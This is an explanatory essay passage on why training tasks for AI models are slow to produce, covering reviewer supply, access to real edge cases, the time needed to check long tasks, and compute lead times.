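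Good supervisors are hard to produce quickly because they usually need experience of the work. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who each check the work of five task builders, and one builder in ten is good enough to become a reviewer after six months. If nobody leaves, the number of reviewers can grow by half every six months, or about 2.25-fold in a year. If one builder in five is good enough, it can grow fourfold. Anthropic's compute costs have been growing slightly faster than that. At the lower rate, the supply of well-checked tasks would fall behind the compute available to train on them, however much the company offered to pay. To catch up, the company could have models do some of the checking, but they might miss the same errors as the model in training.

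Developers may also lack access to the places where edge cases occur. Barber and Denain point out that companies such as Salesforce and Slack understand the edge cases of their own products better than anyone else. Some AI companies have formed partnerships to get this knowledge. For example, Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Other companies refuse access, including Amazon, which has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. A developer can build an imitation of Amazon's site, but it will contain only the problems the developer knows about.

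Long tasks take a long time to check. A task that should take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks, might take a month to build. A second expert then needs another month to attempt it without seeing the solution. If that attempt exposes a fault in the grader, the builder has to repair it and may want a third month for another trial. Each trial costs $24,000 at $150 an hour. A large developer can afford that, but paying double would not shorten the trial.

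Hiring more people increases the number of tasks, since a hundred pairs of experts can build a hundred such tasks in the same three months. The delay matters mainly because models change in the meantime. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a task aimed at a weakness in one model might be finished after the next model had overcome it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected demand to move towards longer tasks, which would make such mismatches more common.

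Compute also has long lead times. Anthropic links its recent efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that knows how much compute it will have in a year can start recruiting and training task builders now, although it cannot yet know which cases its next model will get wrong.

Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by using work that people have already finished. In programming, a task can start from an old version of a code repository, with a known bug and tests that check whether the model has fixed it. A programmer has already fixed the bug, so nobody needs to spend another month proving that the task is possible. Old tax cases, engineering projects and refund disputes could serve the same purpose, but the firms that handled them own most of the records, and someone would still have to work out which old decisions were right.
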